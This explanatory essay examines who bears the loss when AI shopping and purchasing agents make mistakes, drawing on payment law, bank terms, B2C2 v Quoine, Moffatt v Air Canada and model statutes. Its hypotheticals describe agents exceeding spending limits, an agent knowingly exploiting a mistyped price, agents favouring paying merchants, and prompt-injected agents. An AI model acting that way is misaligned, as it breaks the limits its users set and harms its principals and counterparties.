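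A credit card gives the traveller more help when the merchant is at fault. She can dispute a charge for something the merchant did not deliver as agreed, usually within 60 days of the first bill that shows it. She may also be able to raise a contract claim against the merchant as a defence to paying the card issuer. To do so, she must first try to settle the matter with the merchant, and the purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. The location of an online purchase is open to dispute, especially if an agent made it from a data centre.

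These rights don't help if the traveller's agent books the wrong weekend, because the airline kept its promise. They would matter if the airline's website had displayed the wrong date. In another example from Wagman, an airline's agent makes a counteroffer that quietly removes checked bags, and the traveller's agent accepts it. If the counteroffer was misleading, the traveller might have a claim against the airline and could raise it with her card issuer. If it was clear and her agent failed to notice the change, she probably has no claim.

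### Paying in the European Union

Under the EU's main payment law, the revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the bank has to prove that the payer consented to the payment in the form the payer and the bank had agreed. A record that the card was used is not necessarily enough.

If the traveller agreed with her bank that an agent could pay on her behalf up to a set limit, the $900 payment is probably authorised. She could argue that she consented only to a payment for the correct weekend, but PSD2 concerns consent to the payment, not satisfaction with the purchase. A bank that sees only the amount and the airline's name also cannot tell which weekend the ticket is for.

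PSD2 does allow refunds of some authorised payments. A customer has eight weeks to ask for one if the payment went through the merchant, the authorisation did not specify the exact amount, and the amount was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. The traveller's authorisation had no exact amount, but she expected to pay up to $1,000.

A customer whose card is lost or stolen usually owes no more than €50 for unauthorised payments. The customer owes nothing if the bank failed to require strong authentication, meaning at least two independent checks such as a phone and a fingerprint. A customer who committed fraud or was grossly negligent owes the full amount. British rules are similar, with a limit of £35.

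Strong authentication is awkward for agents that act alone. For an online payment, the bank must generally tie the check to a specific amount and payee. The traveller could complete such a check when approving a particular ticket, but not when signing a mandate before anyone knew the airline or the price. Payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier mandate are exempt if the customer passed the check when setting it up. This exemption works for a subscription to one newspaper, but less well for an agent choosing among twenty airlines.

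A company that initiates payments directly from customers' bank accounts normally needs regulatory authorisation in the EU. If a payment through such a company was unauthorised, the bank must refund the customer first and can then recover the money from the company if the company was responsible, so the customer does not have to work out which of the two made the mistake. The rule does not help in the wrong-weekend case, where the payment was authorised, but it shows that a law can separate refunding the customer from establishing fault.

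All three sets of rules probably leave the traveller with the cost of the wrong ticket. They differ more in other disputes.

| Payment method | A thief steals the card and buys a $900 ticket | The airline cancels the flight and refuses a refund |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | The user pays up to $50 after a prompt report, or more after a late one | Regulation E gives no claim against the bank; the card network's chargeback rules may help |
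| US credit card | The user pays up to $50 | The user can dispute the charge with the card issuer, under certain conditions |
| EU card | The user usually pays up to €50 | PSD2 gives no claim against the bank; national law or chargeback rules may help |

The owner of the office purchasing agent has less protection. Regulation E covers only accounts for personal, family or household use. The $50 limit in Regulation Z extends to business credit cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to waive it. For an ordinary bank transfer, the business often bears the loss under American commercial law if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. The firm should therefore negotiate limits on the agent's payments with its bank in advance.

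### The banks change their terms

In October, Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase moved to limit agents' access to customers' accounts. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America wanted rules on who is liable for agents' payments before it relaxed its limits, and thought a person should approve money leaving an account. The banks also have a commercial reason for caution. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

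Banks then changed their contracts. In November Citi updated its user agreement to warn customers against using other companies' agents on its online platforms, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). A Korean report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), says Citi treats everything an authorised agent does as the customer's own act, even if the agent has been hacked. It adds that PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms and that Wells Fargo's changes would take effect on 24 November. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) sums up the banks' message to customers as "you are on your own".

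For a mistake such as the wrong weekend, these terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already provides. They go further when a criminal takes control of the agent. Consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a bank could not use its terms to refuse a refund that the Act requires. But the bank could still argue that the Act does not require a refund because the customer gave the agent access. Even a legally doubtful term may discourage customers who read it from making a claim.

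*California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers. Earlier, in June, the acting superintendent of New York's financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, said the agency wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*).

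At a House hearing on 2 December, lawmakers pressed witnesses on who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority. The payments company FIS told them to look to existing payment rules, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). Banks and courts know how to apply those rules, but in the wrong-weekend example the consumer would usually have to pay. In Britain, the FCA has asked financial firms to work out their liability before they accept agents' instructions, but it has not decided who should pay.

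### Who should bear the loss?

The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, held a panel at its annual conference in November on who pays when an AI agent exceeds a shopper's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wanted the AI provider to bear the loss. The panel also considered how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, since a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

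The case for making the **developer** pay is that it can test and improve the agent and spread the cost of mistakes over many users. If an agent books the wrong date on one in every thousand $900 tickets, refunds cost the developer an average of 90 cents a ticket, which it could add to its price. A traveller cannot spread a $900 loss this way. The developer would object that some users give unclear instructions and others change their minds and blame the agent. If one more traveller in a thousand made a false claim, the average cost would double to $1.80. Signed mandates could expose some of these claims, which would give developers a good reason to use them.

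The **user** chose the agent, set the spending limit and knows what they wanted. Making users pay for the agent's mistakes encourages them to give clear instructions, but they cannot inspect the model or predict when it will misread those instructions. A traveller who gave the right date could have done little more except check the booking afterwards, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

The **merchant** seems to deserve the loss least, because it supplied what the agent ordered. If airlines had to refund every mistaken booking, they would charge all customers more or refuse to deal with agents. A merchant can still easily prevent some mistakes by publishing dates and refund terms in machine-readable form. It should also be liable for offers designed to mislead agents.

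A **bank** can stop suspicious payments and already handles refunds. But the $900 payment to an airline looks normal, and the bank could detect the mistake only by reading the traveller's instructions. Few customers would want their bank to do that for every purchase. The case for making banks refund customers first is stronger after an attack, when the customer is least able to find the person responsible.

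Wagman wants lawmakers or the industry to decide in advance who bears the losses, for example by asking who can prevent each kind of harm at the lowest cost. Clear rules would also let insurers price the risk. Wagman's model is the card industry's "liability shift", which moved certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted chip cards. This gave merchants a strong reason to buy chip readers.

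The comparison is only partly convincing. It is easy to check whether a shop has a chip reader, but the parties will dispute whether the agent misread the instruction or the user wrote it badly. A rule set in advance would work better if it depended on facts that are similarly easy to check. For instance, the developer could bear the loss if its agent bought something non-refundable without asking, and the merchant could bear the loss if it failed to publish its refund terms. The traveller would then recover her $900 without anyone having to decide whether the agent misread her instruction.

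### Mandates that record intent and agents that stay loyal

Wagman also wants mandates to cover a user's priorities, the trade-offs they would accept and when the agent must ask. The instruction "Nothing nonrefundable without asking me" would have prevented the traveller's loss. The parties to a transaction and anyone who later settles a dispute should be able to verify the relevant conditions without seeing the user's private instructions.

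One difficulty is that people do not know all their preferences in advance. The traveller might not think to rule out a six-hour layover until she saw one. If she had to complete a long form before each trip, booking the ticket herself could be quicker. Sellers could also exploit what they learn about buyers. An airline that knew her limit was $1,000 would have little reason to offer her a seat for $700. The protocol would have to let the airline confirm that a price was acceptable without revealing how much more she would pay. Even then, the airline's agent could try several prices to find her limit.

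A duty of loyalty addresses conflicts of interest. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but warns that business models change. If a platform earns fees or advertising money from merchants, its agent may favour them in ways the user cannot see. Financial regulators dealt with a similar problem among brokers and advisers by requiring them to disclose conflicts and act in the client's best interest. Wagman wants enforceable standards for consumer agents too.

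The duty would have to fall on the company that runs the agent. The duty would give a user a claim if a hidden deal led the agent to pay $450 for a $425 item, but it would probably not help the traveller, whose agent acted loyally but made a mistake. Disclosure alone is a weak remedy when the user has delegated the shopping to avoid reading the details, so a rule against favouring sellers who pay would protect users better.

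Wagman doubts that private standards will settle liability. AI companies, card networks and shopping platforms have good reason to agree on credentials and payment formats because they all gain if their systems work together, but each would prefer somebody else to pay for losses. The banks' new terms support this view, although the card industry's liability shift shows that private rules can sometimes allocate losses when a few networks have enough power to impose them.

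### Know Your Agent

Banks must check their customers' identities under "Know Your Customer" rules. "Know Your Agent" checks apply the same idea to software, and usually aim to establish whose agent is acting and what that person allowed it to do. These checks are an industry practice, not yet a general legal duty.

*Fed's Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a similar concern from Christopher Waller, a US Federal Reserve governor. Banks already have to check that the person paying has permission to use the account, and agents require another layer of checks. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders thought banks' identity and fraud controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

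OpenAI asks merchants to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for checking signed requests from bots. When the traveller's agent visits the airline's website, it signs its request with a key belonging to the company that runs it. The website looks up the company's public key and verifies the signature, so the airline can tell which company sent the agent. The airline would need something like a mandate to confirm that the traveller authorised the purchase. The card issuer can separately check the payment token and any limits attached to it.

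These checks would stop an impostor of OpenAI's agent, but not the real agent after a prompt injection, because its signature would still be valid. They also make it easier for a shop to block every agent, which is one reason Perplexity did not want to identify its own.

Wagman would extend Know Your Agent to check whether an agent used its authority as the user intended. A merchant cannot easily check this at the moment of sale, so it would be more practical for an independent body to test agents regularly on sample requests and publish how often they buy the wrong thing. A bank could then set a lower spending limit for an agent with a poor record, and a court would have some evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

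### Paying from a cryptocurrency wallet

An agent can also pay in cryptocurrency. Many projects use stablecoins, which are designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. In x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website replies to an agent's request with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer and resends the request with the transfer attached. Google's protocol has an extension for x402, so an agent can combine a mandate with a stablecoin payment.

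Whoever controls a cryptocurrency wallet's secret key can spend the money in it. If the traveller holds her own key and gives her agent access to it, there may be no bank or card issuer in the transaction. In that case, nobody can order a chargeback, and there is no institution to which the $50 and €50 limits apply. The company behind a stablecoin can sometimes freeze stolen coins, but it is unlikely to do so when an agent has only chosen the wrong weekend.

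The traveller keeps her ordinary legal claims, so she can still sue the airline for breach of contract if it fails to provide the flight. But if she paid by credit card, she can withhold payment while the issuer investigates. If she paid with a stablecoin, the airline already has the money and she has to pursue it. When the seller is a fraudster abroad, she usually can't recover the money. Honest merchants benefit from stablecoin payments because customers can't reverse them with false complaints, and these merchants may offer lower prices in return.

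She may be better protected if a company holds the key for her. In 2023 a federal court in New York treated cryptocurrency as "funds" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which could bring some of these companies under Regulation E. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a similar reading in January 2025 but withdrew it in May. In the EU, a stablecoin tied to a single official currency counts as electronic money, so payment rules can apply to companies that transfer it for customers.

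Cryptocurrency payments can also expose the user and the developer to regulatory action. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) describes a law firm's example of an agent that, to reduce costs, routes a payment through an intermediary that creates regulatory problems. If that intermediary is under American sanctions, the user can face a civil penalty even without knowing about the sanctions, because the law does not require proof of fault. A developer that controls users' keys and moves their money may need a money transmitter licence.

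The simplest protection is to keep little money in the agent's wallet. If the traveller puts in $1,000, a mistake or an attack can cost her no more than that. A program on the blockchain can set narrower limits, such as $200 a day or payments only to approved addresses. Neither would have saved her the $900, but she could have had the program hold the payment until she confirmed the dates.

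## B2C2 v. Quoine: contracts made by software

*B2C2 v. Quoine* is a Singapore case about whether traders must honour contracts that their software made without anyone monitoring it. Contract law determines whether the payer owed the money at all, while payment law mostly determines who bears the cost of a payment that has already gone through.

In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld the contracts, although they priced a cryptocurrency at about 250 times its market value. The programs in the case followed fixed rules, so the ruling is only a partial guide to agents that choose their own terms.

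### Thirteen trades overnight

Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other people can find a deal. The appeal judgment, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), describes what went wrong:

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders.
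2. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran down until very few remained.
3. On 19 April the exchange's software used these few orders to value the accounts of two customers who had borrowed ether. It concluded that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
4. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was asking about 10 bitcoins for each ether. The market rate was about 0.04.

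B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, when it would have received about 12 at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because a filled order was "irreversible" under Quoine's terms. Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the warning was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it.

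B2C2 chose its price deliberately. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of its program, designed it to calculate prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few orders, the program could not have calculated a price and would have stopped, so he gave it a fallback price. He first chose a very high number, then 50 bitcoins, then 10.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In 2005, for example, the same court refused to enforce orders for laser printers that a website had priced at S$66 instead of S$3,854, because the buyers had realised the price was wrong. Singapore's judges can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably.

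Four of the five judges rejected the defence. They readily found that programs can make contracts. In an earlier English case, insurers had to honour policies that their software had issued without their knowledge. The judges reasoned that people who trade through a program accept in advance what it does, at least within its programmed limits.

They also held that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. The programs on both sides had worked as designed, and the buyers' mistake was assuming that the exchange would not break down.

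Even if that error had counted, the judges found that B2C2 did not know of it. Because no person took part in the trades, they looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. The trial judge had considered only what he knew when he wrote the program. The Court of Appeal extended that period to when the contract was made, so a trader who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having written it innocently.

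The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The judges decided that he did not. He had thought such trades unlikely, and had included the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown", but this did not help Quoine because the contracts already existed.

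### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that the contracts were not void from the start, because the buyers had made no mistake about a term. He did not want to stretch the rule that such a mistake makes a contract void, because B2C2's program might have resold the bitcoins to innocent buyers before anyone noticed. He relied instead on equity, a more flexible body of law under which a court can set a contract aside but can refuse if this would harm outsiders.

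Lord Mance asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have seen the trades as anything other than the result of a fundamental error. He thought the majority's test was impossible to meet, because Boonen would have needed to foresee this particular breakdown or believe that every trade at his price must be a mistake. The test was also limited to what the programmer expected beforehand, so it excluded the comparison with market prices that usually exposes a mistake. For example, if a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer recognises the slip by comparing the quote with the market price.

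The majority objected that this was hypothetical, since no human trader had reviewed the trades. Lord Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords," replied that contract law constantly asks what a reasonable person would have understood, whatever the parties actually thought. He also saw no need to guess in this case, because Boonen could tell almost immediately from B2C2's connections to 15 exchanges that the market had not moved, and he named the real cause in his email.

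He did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because a mouse could have caused the same breakdown by eating through a cable. In his view, Quoine's errors were not serious enough to justify a loss of perhaps millions of dollars and a matching windfall for B2C2. Quoine could have written a better cancellation clause, but the law of mistake exists partly to help people who did not plan for the problem.

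He argued that keeping a benefit one knows resulted from a mistake can be as unconscionable as helping to cause the mistake. He cited his own judgment in an English case about a car buyer who insisted on keeping a valuable personal number plate that the seller had accidentally left on the car.

The majority's best answer is that the parties chose a way of trading that gave nobody a chance to check the terms before a trade went through. Traders may resell within seconds, and B2C2's program had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoins, although nobody argued that this prevented a reversal. Lord Mance's test is also harder to apply to smaller errors. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly a mistake, but honest traders could disagree about a price 30% too high on a volatile night. On these facts, though, his result seems fairer, because B2C2 kept a gain that its own director had recognised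 as the product of a breakdown.

### When nobody chose the price

The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judges could therefore trace the price of 10 bitcoins back to the man who had chosen it and consider his reasons.

Suppose a salesperson means to offer an office's AI purchasing agent 40 chairs at $140 each but types $14. The agent writes in its working notes that the price is probably an error, then accepts at once. If a human buyer had done this, the supplier could get out of the contract.

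Under the majority's test, a court would look for a programmer who knew of the pricing mistake. The laboratory that trained the language model did not consider chair purchases, the software company wrote general instructions, and the firm only asked for good prices. The agent recorded the suspicion, but the law does not recognise software as a person with knowledge. The firm might therefore keep $5,600 worth of chairs for $560.

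Low and Mik, two academics whom the majority quotes, had warned of a similar result, in which anyone who trades by algorithm becomes immune from the law of mistake. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee the *type* of mistake. The law would then apply to a firm that told its agent to accept any price that looked like a typing error. Under the extended time limit, it would also apply to a firm that saw its agent do this repeatedly and left it running. It would probably not apply to a firm that never read the notes.

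Making the model deterministic would not solve the problem, because nobody would have chosen the answer it gives every time. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, so a later court could adopt a different test for language models without overruling the decision. Lord Mance's test needs little adjustment, because a court can ask what a reasonable buyer would have thought of a $14 office chair whatever kind of software accepted the offer.

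### What the statutes settle

American legislation clearly allows software to make contracts. The main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" the agents' actions. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

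UETA's drafters had simple programs in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stocks run low. But they foresaw software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says the Act suggests that consumer purchases by today's agents can be valid.

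Section 10 covers errors, but it mostly protects people who transact with machines. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must promptly report the mistake, follow instructions to return or destroy anything received, and have gained no benefit from it. A shop can prevent such cancellations by showing a confirmation screen, but it cannot remove the right by contract.

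This does not help a firm whose own agent orders sixty chairs instead of six. UETA's official comment treats that as a system error and leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have detected it. American courts can release a mistaken party if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, so the firm would have to show that the supplier had reason to know the order for sixty was a mistake.

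The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York if the deal affects interstate or foreign commerce. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, a court cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it. This protection applies only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind, and Congress did not specify when an action is attributable.

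UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) goes further by expressly covering systems that are not deterministic. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and its model law has legal force only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone is not a reason to deny attribution.

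Countries can add an optional article on unexpected actions. It stops the other party from relying on an action if two conditions are met:

- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

This is close to Lord Mance's approach, but the article does not specify when the other party must have known. The two buyers would have a strong case if a court considered what B2C2 knew the next morning. If the court considered only what B2C2 knew when the contracts were made, B2C2 could again point out that its staff had not seen the trades.

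### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can also owe money because its software gave false information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page of the website, the airline did not accept applications after travel.

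In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

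Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, a tort, rather than breach of contract, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. A supplier suing on a contract that an AI agent signed would instead have to prove that the agent's promise counted as the firm's. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it hard for a company to blame its own software.

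### A $50,000 contract and a $2,000 limit

Suppose the purchasing agent signs a contract for $50,000 of office furniture. The firm had set a $2,000 limit, but only in the agent's instructions, which the supplier could not see. A court could attribute the promise to the firm in three ways.

| Approach | What the court asks | Does the contract bind the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a tool | Did the firm use the agent to make contracts? | Yes |
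| Analogy with apparent authority | Did the firm lead the supplier to believe that the agent could sign? | Yes, if the firm presented the agent as its buyer; no, if only the agent vouched for itself |
| The other side's knowledge | Should the supplier have realised that the firm did not expect this order? | Yes, unless the order was plainly out of character |

**The tool approach**, the simplest, treats the agent like the firm's other equipment. If a firm's printer adds an extra zero to an order form, the supplier can normally rely on the form, and it could likewise rely on an order from the agent. UETA's comments and UNCITRAL's basic rule support this approach. It gives suppliers certainty and encourages the firm to enforce its limit through software that the agent cannot override. It can also be harsh, because the firm would have to pay for an absurd order unless the law of mistake or fraud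 released the firm.

**Apparent authority** depends on the firm's conduct, such as telling suppliers that the agent handles all orders. Giving the agent the purchasing manager's email address might also be enough, because a supplier could reasonably assume that whoever used it had a manager's usual powers. If the agent alone had vouched for its authority, the firm would have a good defence. The supplier would then have nobody to sue for the false claim, because software cannot be liable.

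The firm could lose this defence by ratifying the contract, for example if managers learned of the order and still used the furniture. The American Arbitration Association has warned that ratification could bind companies to deals their agents made outside the intended limits, according to the news site Forkast. The outcome is less clear if the agent accepts the delivery and pays the first instalment before any manager knows. Ratification ordinarily requires the principal to know the important facts, so the agent should not be able to ratify its own unauthorised order.

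Under **the knowledge approach**, the outcome depends on how the order looked to the supplier. For a firm with 300 employees that was moving offices, $50,000 of furniture would seem normal. If a firm with six employees had never spent more than $1,900 and now ordered 350 chairs, the supplier should have asked a person to confirm. Under UNCITRAL's optional article, the firm would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the order. That could be difficult, because agents are well known to sometimes ignore limits written in their instructions.

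Even if the contract binds the firm, the firm may owe less than $50,000. If it refuses delivery and the supplier resells the furniture for $44,000, the supplier can usually claim the $6,000 difference and its extra expenses.

It is probably fairest to treat the agent as the firm's tool, with an exception for what the supplier knew or should have known. The supplier could not see the $2,000 limit, while the firm could have enforced it or told its suppliers. A short notice that a manager must sign any order above $2,000 would also defeat most claims of apparent authority.

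### Proposals to settle it in advance

Businesses that trade regularly can agree on the answer themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses they can use. The European Law Institute (ELI), a law-reform body, is preparing the clauses with UNCITRAL. When the working draft appeared in May, ELI had not adopted it.

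The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice could decide who pays for the $50,000 order:

- **Outside the contract's limits.** The order is unexpected if the firm and the supplier had written the $2,000 ceiling into their agreement.
- **Outside reasonable expectations.** The result depends on the kind of agent and what the parties had agreed to use it for.
- **Outside the user's settings.** The order may be unexpected even if the supplier could not see the ceiling, provided that the firm set it in accordance with the agreement.

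The last definition could make a supplier bear the risk of a limit it could not check. Another draft clause reduces this risk by requiring each party to ensure that its system's settings match the contract.

Governments have moved more slowly. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to adopt UNCITRAL's model or issue non-binding recommendations and voluntary contract terms, with a study due in 2026. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission, which wrote UETA, lists seven new projects in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), none of which concerns AI agents or electronic contracts.

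New rules will also have to cover suppliers that use their own agents. Suppose the purchasing agent tells the supplier's agent, "My limit is $2,000, but I can sign for the whole order." No employee of the supplier reads the message. If only human knowledge counts, the supplier can enforce the $50,000 contract even though the warning was in its records. A court could avoid this by asking what a reasonable salesperson would have understood from the same message, as Lord Mance did with the trades. The supplier would then have to check with the firm before relying on the order.
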